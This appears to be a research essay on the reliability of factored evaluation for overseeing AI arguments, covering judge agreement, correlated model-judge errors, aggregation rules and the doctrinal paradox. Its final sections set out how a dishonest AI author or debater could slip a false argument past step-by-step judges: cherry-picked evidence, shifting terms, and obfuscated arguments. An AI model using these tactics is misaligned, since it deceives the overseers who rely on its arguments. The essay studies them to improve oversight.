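- Among the undecided factual claims, 26% involved general knowledge that the paragraph didn't state, and 24% involved the definitions of the labels themselves.

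Judging each step in isolation would probably reduce the disagreement caused by invalid earlier inferences. The annotators saw the whole chain and had to decide how to treat a step that came after a mistake, while a judge in factored evaluation assumes the premises are true. Jacovi and colleagues thought better instructions could also remove some of the disagreement, but they had already revised theirs during the pilots.

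Agreement was higher for steps of legal reasoning, with a mean kappa of 0.82. But that mean comes from only ten chains, so a few difficult ones could have changed it a lot.

### Longer proofs

Labeling the steps of a hard proof takes a lot of work. For *Hard2Verify*, the set of AI-written competition solutions on which Barkallah and colleagues tested their method, 52 annotators worked through four rounds and spent about 90 minutes per solution. An overseer could rarely put this much work into checking an ordinary argument. The final labels also don't show how well the judges would have agreed after one round.

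Agreement between judges of model-written proofs in graph theory, measured by kappa, was between 0.52 and 0.57. Outside mathematics, judges agreed exactly on 65% of claims made by an AI laboratory agent, a little below the predicted 70%.

*IMProofBench* (2025) is a benchmark of research-level proof problems. Several experts independently graded the answers to 18 of its questions, which allowed 144 comparisons between two graders. They rated overall progress from 0 to 3, and their grades were identical in 56.2% of comparisons (kappa 0.40) and within one point of each other in 89.6%.

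The graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each answer. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic, where coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. The 66.7% figure may overstate their agreement, since it excludes every comparison in which a grader chose "Not Sure" or "N/A".

This counts against premise 3, because "incorrect logic" is close to the question that a judge of a single step has to answer. But these graders had to search a whole answer for bad logic, so some of their disagreement may have arisen because one found a mistake that the other never noticed. Two judges who are given the same step can't disagree for that reason. The figures don't show how much of the disagreement would disappear if judges were given single steps.

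### First Proof's referees

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians take research problems they have solved but not yet published and give them to AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, held in spring 2026. Four systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. One system returned nothing for one problem because of a technical failure, leaving 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each.

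Thirty specialists refereed them, three for each problem, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. The solutions carried random animal names instead of the names of the systems. Editors assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it seemed. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had to reach their own judgments, and they chose among four grades:

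- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining objections are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors that the author can readily correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- *Reject*: the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

Some referees weren't sure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to call revisions minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix the problem that they wouldn't need to see the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The first two grades counted as a pass. The editors read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

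The published table shows the referees' grades as colours, which *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) writes out. There are exactly 100 of them. The referees were unanimous on 30 of the 39 solutions and split on these nine, where the number is the problem and the letter is the AI system:

| Solution | Referees' grades | Editors' verdict |
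|---|---|---|
| 1A (computability theory) | Flawless, minor | Minor |
| 1B | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| 1C | Flawless, minor | Minor |
| 4A (metric geometry) | Major, reject | Reject |
| 7A (combinatorial topology) | Flawless, flawless, minor | Flawless |
| 7B | Minor, minor, major | Minor |
| 7C | Flawless, minor, minor | Flawless |
| 7D | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor |
| 8A (matroids) | Major, major, reject | Reject |

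(The editors' written summaries have all the referees of 1B and 1C asking for minor revisions. If the summaries are right and the table is wrong, there were seven splits.)

Only one of these splits, on 7B, was about whether the solution should pass. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the 100 grades, is 0.74 on the four-grade scale and 0.96 for pass or fail. Alpha for pass or fail is still 0.95 without the weakest system, which failed nine of its ten problems and may have been easier to grade.

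These figures are remarkably high for research mathematics, and much higher than those for REVEAL's questions about everyday facts. The referees had advantages that few overseers can give their judges. They specialized in the area of each problem, had a practical rule for the hardest boundary, and could ask colleagues in the same room. In solution 5C, the system cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and handling the exceptions was the whole difficulty of the problem. All three referees rejected the solution, but the editors note that a non-specialist would have had trouble pinpointing the error.

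The splits have different causes. Those on problem 1 were largely over citation and wording, which had no bearing on whether the proofs were valid. Referees of 1B and 1C complained that the solutions used an approach known from the literature without citing it, and one of the two referees of 1A had concerns about its wording.

The referees of 8A disagreed about a more substantial problem. The proof relies on a "fact" about matroids that is supposedly in the literature, but one of the cited works proves only a special case and another is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They all saw the same gap but disagreed about whether a proof with a gap that large, which can probably be filled, is damaged or worthless. A judge who saw only this step would also have to decide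 how much the gap matters.

The editors didn't simply count votes. They rejected 8A although two of its three referees had asked for major revisions. Solutions 7C and 7D received the same three grades, but the editors called 7C flawless and asked for minor revisions to 7D. Someone who saw only the verdicts would conclude that the referees had graded 7C higher.

### Is there an error at all?

Deciding whether a proof passes is easier than applying the weakest-link rule, because a proof in this batch could pass with several small errors. So it matters whether the referees agreed that an accepted proof contained an error.

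The table allows a rough test because it separates minor revisions where the mathematics is correct and only the citations need work from those where the referee pointed out a mathematical error or gap, either in the summary or in comments on the text. Of the seventeen solutions that passed, eight had at least one referee who reported a mathematical error or gap and at least one who did not. On another eight, no referee reported one, and on the last, both did.

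When a referee reported an error in an accepted proof, another referee of that proof also reported one only about a third of the time. Alpha for the presence of an error in the 17 accepted proofs is 0.11, so agreement was barely better than chance. When a referee failed a solution, the others also failed it about 98% of the time.

Seventeen proofs are a small sample. Nobody asked the referees for a complete list of errors, so a referee may have noticed a gap and thought it too trivial to mention. But differing over what is worth mentioning is also a disagreement about standards. For solution 2B, one referee noted an unclear step that follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. Whether this counts as a gap depends on which formulas the reader knows. For 9B, two of the three referees were recorded as finding a mathematical problem, while the editors write that the solution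 contained no technical errors.

Premise 3 therefore holds up well when specialists judge whether a proof basically works, but poorly when they judge whether it contains any error. Asking judges to accept or reject each step is closer to the second question. It would be sensible to borrow First Proof's practical test, so that a judge could pass a step with a gap if any competent person could fill it without supervision. The weakest-link rule would then apply only to the remaining gaps. Nobody seems to have tried this with isolated judges, who might find it hard to tell which gaps a competent person could fill.

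First Proof changed its grading for the third batch in October 2026. Thirty reviewers graded correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work separately, so complaints about citations should not affect the grade for correctness (First Proof, 2026). Wrong answers could also score below zero, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. Because both the problems and the scoring were new, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against combining the two batches into one success rate. Comparisons of how well their referees agreed need the same caution.

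### How disagreement becomes a gold label

Researchers testing a model judge need a *gold label*, a single verdict they treat as the right answer, for each proof or step. If the human judges disagreed, someone has to turn their verdicts into one. There are several ways to do this, and each loses different information.

Judges who disagree can discuss their grades. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), five experts graded model-written proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. Two of them first graded 108 solutions independently and discussed their disagreements to settle on a common standard. In the main study, two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions and discussed any grades that differed by more than one point.

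Discussion is good for correcting slips, but it also produces agreement when one person is more confident or stubborn rather than right, and the final grade looks the same in either case. Up to 60% of the solutions had only one grader, so there was no second opinion to reveal that grader's mistakes. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment before they decided. If they sometimes followed it, the labels will make AI judges look more accurate than they are.

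Another way to resolve disagreements is to bring in a third judge. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, recruited 48 experts with graduate training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, who spent more than 1,000 hours in all. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's solutions on a six-level scale from 0 to 1, and a third settled their disagreements. The scale distinguishes fundamental logical failures (0.25) from oversights in the writing (0.9), and graders were instructed to give full credit to complete proofs that took a different route from the reference solution.

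Adding a third judge settles a disagreement quickly, but the label then depends on who that judge is. Suppose 30% of qualified experts would reject a certain proof and 70% would accept it. Two randomly chosen experts will disagree about it 42% of the time. If a third expert breaks ties, the proof will be labelled bad about 22% of the time and good about 78% of the time. Either way, the dataset records only the final label, not the 30/70 split among experts.

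Researchers can also set the disputed cases aside. REVEAL leaves the 18% of answers with an undecided step out of its main test set and publishes them separately with all the individual labels. Leaving them out is fair to the model judges, since nobody can say which label is right for the undecided steps. But the remaining cases are easier, so a judge's score on them will overestimate how well it judges arguments in general. Some of the remaining labels are also uncertain, because a vote of three to two counts as decided.

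*RMA* (2026), which describes a system for research mathematics, is stricter. At least three experts assessed the solutions to each problem from First Proof's first batch. The paper reports a solution as correct or incorrect only if all the experts agreed on that verdict. It reports the rest as inconclusive, so readers at least learn which cases those were. The number of inconclusive cases depends heavily on what the experts are asked. Under the same rule, one of the 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch would be inconclusive on whether it passes, while eight of the 17 accepted solutions would be inconclusive on whether they contain a mathematical error.

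For factored evaluation, the most useful dataset would include every judge's verdict and explanation along with the gold label. An overseer could then see whether a model judge is uncertain about the same steps people disagree about. A model that assigns a 95% probability that a step is correct, when experts split three to two, may match the gold label and still be badly overconfident.

### When a model and a human grader disagree

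Researchers often report a model judge's reliability by correlating its grades with human ones. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used an automatic grader to mark 840 olympiad-style proofs that 14 models had written and human experts had already graded. The average automatic and human grades correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

But averages can agree even when individual grades differ. If the grader gives full marks to one worthless proof and none to one perfect proof, the average stays the same. The breakdown by solution showed that the grader sometimes missed high-level errors in logic and sometimes penalized correct solutions for being unconventional. The researchers recommend using the grader to supplement human checking, not replace it. The correlation is little help to an overseer deciding about one argument, who needs that argument's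 grade to be right.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that wrote proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and submitted each one only after a panel of model judges had accepted it. The official graders gave four of the proofs full marks, but gave those for problems 3 and 6 only one point each out of seven. A separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards also credited those two. The two groups of model judges therefore agreed on flawed proofs, presumably because both missed the same flaws.

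Model judges can also report errors in correct proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model judge compared AI-written proofs with human ones and reported the errors it found, and two of the paper's authors then checked each report. In three cases, the judge had marked an AI proof as wrong for leaving out cubes. The human proof covered cubes, but the statement to be proved didn't mention them, so the AI's proofs were correct and complete. The judge had treated the longer human proof as the standard, a mistake similar to one Kumar and colleagues found when they showed judges a second good summary.

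Even the same kind of model can reach different verdicts depending on whose work it is judging. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested a system that builds proofs from many small recorded results. In one version, the models that proposed each result also reviewed it, using the prompts written for a separate verifier, and rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh verifier re-examined 206 of the results they had accepted and rejected 20, so one problem that the system had supposedly solved no longer counted as solved. Those 206 weren't a random sample, so the rejection rate across all the accepted results could be higher or lower than one in ten.

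Each of these comparisons treats one side's judgments as correct, usually the human's. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap, openly available models match human pass-or-fail grades as well as leading models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. But this kind of score counts every disagreement with the human grades as the model's mistake, even though some of those grades may be wrong.

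If a human grader mislabels 10% of a set of proofs, a perfect judge would score only 90% against those labels, while a judge that repeated all the grader's mistakes would score 100%. Some of the apparent errors of good model judges may actually be mistakes in the human labels, and that share is likely to grow as the judges improve.

Researchers could ask a stronger model to settle the disputes, but it may make the same mistakes as the judges. An arbiter that accepted the flawed olympiad proofs on problems 3 and 6, as the judges did, would have concluded that the official graders were wrong. Cases where an arbiter agrees with the model judges would still be worth a second human check. To find out how often the original grader was wrong, specialists would have to check the disputed passages themselves, without knowing which side gave which verdict.

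## Combining step verdicts into a verdict on the whole

Once the judges have rated every step, the overseer has to turn their ratings into one decision about the argument. Premise 4 of the case for factored evaluation is that the overseer can do this reliably. Even for a short argument, the decision can depend on the rule the overseer uses to combine the ratings.

### One argument under several rules

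Suppose that the argument for Line A has five steps and that five judges rate each one. These are invented credences, in per cent and sorted from lowest to highest:

| Step | The five credences | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 85, 90, 95, 95 | 90 |
| 2 | 60, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 85 |
| 3 | 20, 70, 80, 85, 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 65, 75, 85, 90, 90 | 85 |
| 5 | 55, 80, 90, 90, 95 | 90 |

One option is the percentile-and-threshold rule from the 2020 experiment, followed by the weakest-link rule. The *product rule* instead multiplies the steps' probabilities together and compares the result with a threshold. The first three rows below use settings from Ought's analysis:

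| Rule | Number that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every step's median is above 75% | Lowest median: 80% | Accept |
| Every step's 25th percentile is above 50% | Lowest: 70% | Accept |
| Every step's 1st percentile is above 23% | Lowest: 22% | Reject |
| The product of the medians is above 50% | 47% | Reject |

The 1st-percentile rule rejects the argument because one judge gave step 3 a credence of 20%. The product rule also rejects it, and would do so even if that judge had said 60%, because the moderate doubts about all five steps combine to lower the product.

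The product is the probability that all five steps hold, provided the doubts about them are independent. Without that assumption, we can only tell from the medians that the probability is between 30% and 80%. It is 80% if the doubts overlap completely, for instance because every step depends on the same shaky forecast. It is 30% if no two steps would ever fail together, since the doubts of 10, 15, 20, 15 and 10 points then add to 70. An overseer who looks only at the weakest step is in effect assuming complete overlap, which is the most optimistic case.

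### What length does to small errors

In a long argument, the difference between these rules becomes enormous. If an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to hold and independent of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Every step would pass almost any threshold, so the weakest-link rule would accept an argument that probably contains a failed step. Better judges wouldn't help, because the judges who said 99% were right. For a 90% chance that all 100 steps hold, each step would have to be about 99.9% likely. (The conclusion can still be true when a step fails, but then the argument hasn't shown it.)

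Judges' own mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose every step is sound, but a judge wrongly rejects a step 10% of the time. With one judge per step, a 5-step argument passes with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and a 50-step argument passes with probability 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

Several judges per step can largely solve this problem if their mistakes are independent. A majority of three rejects a sound step only when at least two of them err, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With seven judges, at least four must err, and the probability falls to 0.0027. The table shows how often a sound argument passes:

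| Steps | One judge per step | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.87 |

Having seven judges check each of 50 steps takes 350 judgments, which would be expensive with people but is feasible with models. The calculation depends heavily on the judgments being independent, though.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

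Suppose instead that all judges wrongly reject the same 4% of sound steps, perhaps because of unusual wording, and that each judge errs independently on 6.25% of the rest. Each judge's overall error rate is still 10%. But a sound 50-step argument now passes with probability 0.07 under majorities of three and 0.13 under majorities of seven, down from 0.24 and 0.87. Even a thousand judges per step would not raise the second probability above 0.13, the chance that none of the 50 steps misleads every judge (0.96⁵⁰).

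A formula from survey statistics expresses this loss as a number of *effective votes*. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the judges always err on the same items. In the example above, *ρ* is 0.375, so the seven judges are worth about 2.2. However many judges there are, they are never worth more than 1/*ρ*.

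Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, a task close to judging step validity. The right answer was the one 100 people gave most often. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes.

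All nine models were wrong about 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong about fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. An overseer who treated unanimity as near-proof would therefore be badly misled.

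The obvious remedies didn't work. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Using only the best model from each developer reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose members err independently, except for one unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

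Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed that such disagreement can reflect two stable camps. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes, while samples of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison probably overstates the human figure, since those labels came from the same crowd that defined the right answers.

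*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar loss in a panel that validates machine-made labels for e-commerce. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The gap was much smaller in Kohli's panel (0.44 within families and 0.39 between them). The *SynthAVE* panel still did better than any of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its judges share mistakes. But an overseer should measure how often the judges err together before relying on calculations that assume they err independently.

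### Giving one judge a veto

A majority vote helps only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each of seven independent judges has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle fault in a step. A majority will reject the step only 29% of the time, which is worse than asking one judge. If a single objection is enough to reject the step, the seven catch the fault 97% of the time. But if the same judges each wrongly reject sound steps 10% of the time, this rule also rejects 52% of sound steps, and a sound five-step argument passes only 2.5% of the time.

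The best depth-2 setting in Ought's 2020 experiment used the 1st percentile of each step's ratings, with a threshold of 23%. This almost gave each judge a veto, because the 1st percentile was effectively the step's lowest rating. The rule caught bad steps that only a few judges doubted, but it becomes stricter with every added judge. If 3% of the ratings for sound steps fall below the threshold by chance, a tree with four sound steps passes about 61% of the time with four judges per step, 38% with eight and 14% with sixteen. So very few stray low ratings are needed to explain why the 2020 setting rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, although some of those trees had real faults.

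With 101 judges, the 1st percentile is the second-lowest rating, so a single judge can no longer veto a step. The "1st percentile, 23%" rule therefore sets a different test depending on the number of judges. In the 2020 experiment, some steps had many more ratings than others, so those steps were harder to pass.

Software that checks proofs often rejects a proof if any check finds an error. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) apply this rule by having a model check the same proof several times. In their most efficient version, the model first checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half and then on each quarter. A proof that fails at one stage doesn't go on to the next, so the model doesn't look for subtle errors in obviously bad proofs.

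They tested this with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. The published scores imply that a single check caught about 66% of the flawed proofs and accepted 92% of the sound ones. With up to seven checks and a veto, the model caught 82% of the flawed proofs and accepted 85% of the sound ones. Majority voting over repeated checks of the whole proof changed almost nothing. Huang and colleagues explain that any one check is unlikely to find an error, so the checks that miss it outnumber the one that finds it.

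They also read through cases in which the veto had rejected a proof that the graders had marked as correct, and sorted the models' objections:

| Model | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The risk of giving a judge a veto evidently depends on the judge. Most objections from the stronger models were right, while nearly all of those from the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B were wrong. The samples are small, and the researchers were judging their own method, but the pattern fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that weak isolated judges are a danger.

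Barkallah and colleagues, whose method rewrites a proof into modules, also accept a proof only if every run accepts it. More runs can only add objections, so they miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. The benefit depends on whether different runs find different errors. On the refereed proofs from First Proof, one run of the ordinary model judge found 54% of the errors. If runs were independent, two would find about 79%, but extra runs hardly raised the figure. With the full method, the share of errors found rose only from 66% to 71%. A model that misses an error once will probably miss it again, so on hard proofs, letting any run veto acceptance can add false alarms while catching few additional errors.

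### Majorities for every step and against the conclusion

A different problem can arise even if every judge is careful and consistent. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager noticed it in courts with several judges, and it is now known as the *doctrinal paradox*. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, illustrates it with a defendant who is liable if and only if a contract was valid and the defendant broke it:

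| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row follows the law, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. With three premises, a majority can accept each premise even though every judge rejects the conclusion. This happens when each of three judges rejects a different premise.

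In factored evaluation, the overseer wouldn't see this conflict, because each judge sees one step and nobody votes on the whole argument. The overseer would see a majority for every step and accept an argument that every judge might have rejected after reading all of it.

That isn't necessarily bad. Suppose that all *k* premises are true and that each judge is right about any one premise with probability *p*, independently of the other premises and the other judges. A judge accepts the whole argument only if they get every premise right, which has probability *pᵏ*. List shows that if *p* is above 0.5 but *pᵏ* is below 0.5, a large enough panel will almost certainly accept every premise and reject the conclusion. The panel avoids the paradox only if each judge is right about each premise more than 71% of the time with two premises, 87% with five and 98.6% with fifty. Judges who are right about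 95% of the steps would therefore reject a sound 50-step argument if they voted on the whole, but would accept it if they voted on each step and followed the majorities.

If a premise is false, voting on the conclusion has the advantage. For three independent judges who are each right about a premise 70% of the time, the two procedures accept an argument with two premises this often:

| | Vote on each premise | Vote on the conclusion |
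|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | 61% | 49% |
| One premise is false | 17% | 11% |

Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, conclude that voting on the premises is clearly better if the group wants to reach the truth without any mistakes on the way. If only the final answer matters, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable, but usually isn't. An overseer who mainly fears false acceptances might prefer voting on the conclusion even if it is somewhat less accurate. But it requires judges who can assess the whole argument, and factored evaluation exists because such judges are scarce.

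No voting rule avoids every difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes an impossibility theorem by Dietrich and List about rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule works for any consistent combination of individual opinions.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of verdicts.
- It decides each claim only from the votes on that claim.
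- It adopts any verdict on which everyone agrees.

When the claims are connected as in the contract case, the only rule that meets all four is to copy the opinions of one fixed judge. Every other response gives something up:

| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | The group can accept a conclusion that most judges, or all of them, reject |
| Vote only on the conclusion | Every judge must assess the whole argument, and the group may have no agreed reasons |
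| Vote in a fixed order and let earlier results bind later ones | The order can decide the outcome |
| Pick the consistent set of verdicts closest to the judges' own | Several sets can be equally close, as three are in the contract case |
| Assume that opinions line up along a single dimension | The overseer can't make them do so |
| Leave some claims undecided | The group may give no verdict on the conclusion |

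Factored evaluation with majority votes uses the first response. Letting it leave a claim undecided could also be useful, since the overseer can then send that claim to a specialist.

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on whole chains of thought. The system samples several chains for one question, takes a vote on the answer that gives better-scoring chains more weight, and withholds its answer if the winner's share of the vote is too small. On the GSM8K word problems, a simple majority vote was right 82.3% of the time and the weighted vote 87.4%. When the system withheld its answer on fewer than 5% of the problems, it was right on 90.1% of the rest.

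The researchers choose the cut-off using problems with known answers, so that the expected share of questions the system answers wrongly stays below a chosen limit. They also prove that withholding improves accuracy only if right answers clear the cut-off more often than wrong ones. In Kohli's panel, for example, a split vote was a useful warning. The majority was right on 90.9% of the pairs where the models were unanimous and 63.1% of the rest. The warning is less useful when most judges make the same mistake, because the vote then leans heavily towards the wrong answer.

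### Judges who notice a conflict and rule anyway

Model judges sometimes settle a question even when they have the option of leaving it open. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models claims with evidence from a fact-checking dataset and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting or not enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

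Four newer models, tested separately, gave a one-sided verdict on 21% to 48% of the 150 claims labelled "conflicting", even though the prompt explained when to use that label, gave three examples and told them not to label a conflicting case as refuted.

Xu then asked each model, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained both material support for the claim and material evidence against it. The model had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Where their one-sided verdicts had been correct, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time. (The other two models often failed to report a conflict even where their own verdict had been "conflicting", so we can't conclude much about them from this test.) In about two thirds of the mistaken verdicts,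 the judge could identify the evidence on both sides but hadn't acted on it. The models may not have considered the conflict while writing the original verdict, since they reported it only when asked directly.

The dataset's labels are a weak point. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims, one judged three to be conflicting and the other judged two, with none in common. Some of the models' one-sided verdicts may therefore be reasonable.

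If a judge can see the conflict when asked, a natural remedy is to ask first. Xu had each model list the evidence for and against a claim, and then give a verdict with its own list in view. The table shows how often this changed two kinds of error:

| Model | One-sided verdict on a conflicting claim | "Conflicting" verdict on a one-sided claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% → 18% | 9% → 20% |
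| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% → 22% | 5% → 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% → 39% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% → 25% | Fell by 5 points |

Three of the four models improved on conflicting claims, but most of their one-sided verdicts remained. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 17 of these errors but made 11 new ones by calling one-sided evidence conflicting, so it had mostly become more likely to use that label. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without a measurable rise in false "conflicting" verdicts. The changes for Mistral Small 4, and the rise in Claude Sonnet 5's false "conflicting" verdicts, are small enough to be chance. About two thirds of the one-sided verdicts that GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still gave on conflicting claims contradicted items they had listed themselves, even though they had the list in front of them.

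Voting can also hide a conflict that one judge has detected. The three-model panel gave a one-sided verdict on 27 conflicting claims for which all three votes are available. The models were unanimous on 14 of these, and on the other 13 two models outvoted a third that did not take a side. Letting any one model impose the verdict "conflicting" reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 19% to 10%, but, as vetoes usually do, it also reduced accuracy on the one-sided claims, from 78% to 67%.

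Xu also tried having a fixed rule make the final decision instead of the judges. A model split each claim into subclaims and rated the evidence for each. Much like the weakest-link rule, the fixed rule called a claim supported only if the evidence supported every important subclaim. Accuracy on the one-sided claims fell to 39%, half of what the panel achieved by voting on whole claims. Under the fixed rule, a doubt about a side issue counted as much as a doubt about the main question.

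## Arguments whose flaw no single step reveals

Premise 1 of the case for factored evaluation is that any argument for a false conclusion contains at least one step that a judge can recognise as bad. Ought's judges missed the gap in the argument about the film banned in China, but a more careful reader could have found it in the same text. Some false arguments would get past even careful readers. An author can produce one by accident, and an AI system whose training rewards convincing people might produce many.

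One way to hide a flaw from every judge is to select the evidence. Suppose the planning documents contain ten forecasts, three favouring Line A and seven favouring Line B, and the AI system quotes only the three. Each judge of a quotation correctly confirms that it favours Line A, and the judge of the root claim correctly finds that three such forecasts make the claim likely. If each forecast independently has a 60% chance of picking the busier line, and both lines are equally likely to be busier at the start, these three make Line A 77% likely to be busier. All ten together make it only 16% likely. A judge who knew that the author had picked the best three of ten should barely move from 50%, because an author could usually find three favourable forecasts even if Line B were busier. Someone who omits context by accident will sometimes leave out evidence for the conclusion, which a dishonest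 author would keep.

A term can also change meaning between steps. One judge reads that 41,000 people live near Line A's stops and accepts the subclaim "Line A will serve 41,000 people". Another judge is given this subclaim and a forecast that Line B will carry 30,000 passengers a day, and accepts that Line A will be busier. The first judge took "serve" to mean "run near the homes of", and the second took it to mean "carry". Each step is valid under its judge's reading, but no single reading makes both valid.

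An argument can also be so large that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose the AI system adds up 3,000 small forecasts, one for each street near Line A, and a few of them are far too high. A transport expert knows that lines like this one never carry so many people, so something must be wrong. But each forecast looks reasonable by itself, and the expert can't tell which ones to reject.

### Obfuscated arguments in physics debates

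The last problem came up in the debates Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win, the team changed the rules. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a tactic they couldn't stop, the *obfuscated argument*. As far as they could tell, it worked for every physics question they had been studying.

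The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false claims that will support almost anything.

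Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. To argue for a false claim *F*, choose a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and assert:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The arguer can defend the first by choosing another uncertain statement *B* and asserting both "if *B*, then *A*" and "if that conditional is true, then *A* is true". The second can be defended the same way with a statement *C*. There are now four claims, each with a one in four chance of being the only false one. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A judge who calls each claim 99.9% likely is making no mistake, and the whole argument passes under the weakest-link rule. Even multiplying the claims' probabilities together, as if they were independent, would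 give the argument a 37% chance of being sound, although its conclusion is certainly false.

An honest critic can know from independent evidence that an argument contains an error without being able to find the faulty step. A standard example is RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but to identify it they would have to find a factor, and there is no known efficient way to do that.

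Debate relies on the critic to choose which subclaim the next round examines. A critic who has to choose at random between two halves of the argument each round will reach the single false claim among 1,024 in only one debate out of 1,024. In all the others, the judge sees a true claim and rules for the dishonest debater. The judge also cannot just believe a critic who insists that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about any long, sound argument.

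The honest arguments in the physics debates were long as well. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. At the ends of its branches, the two debaters' probabilities for a claim differed by at most about four percentage points, such as 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. An expert might find a dishonest argument suspicious because it approaches the problem in a strangely messy way, but that suspicion comes from having solved many physics problems and is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't.

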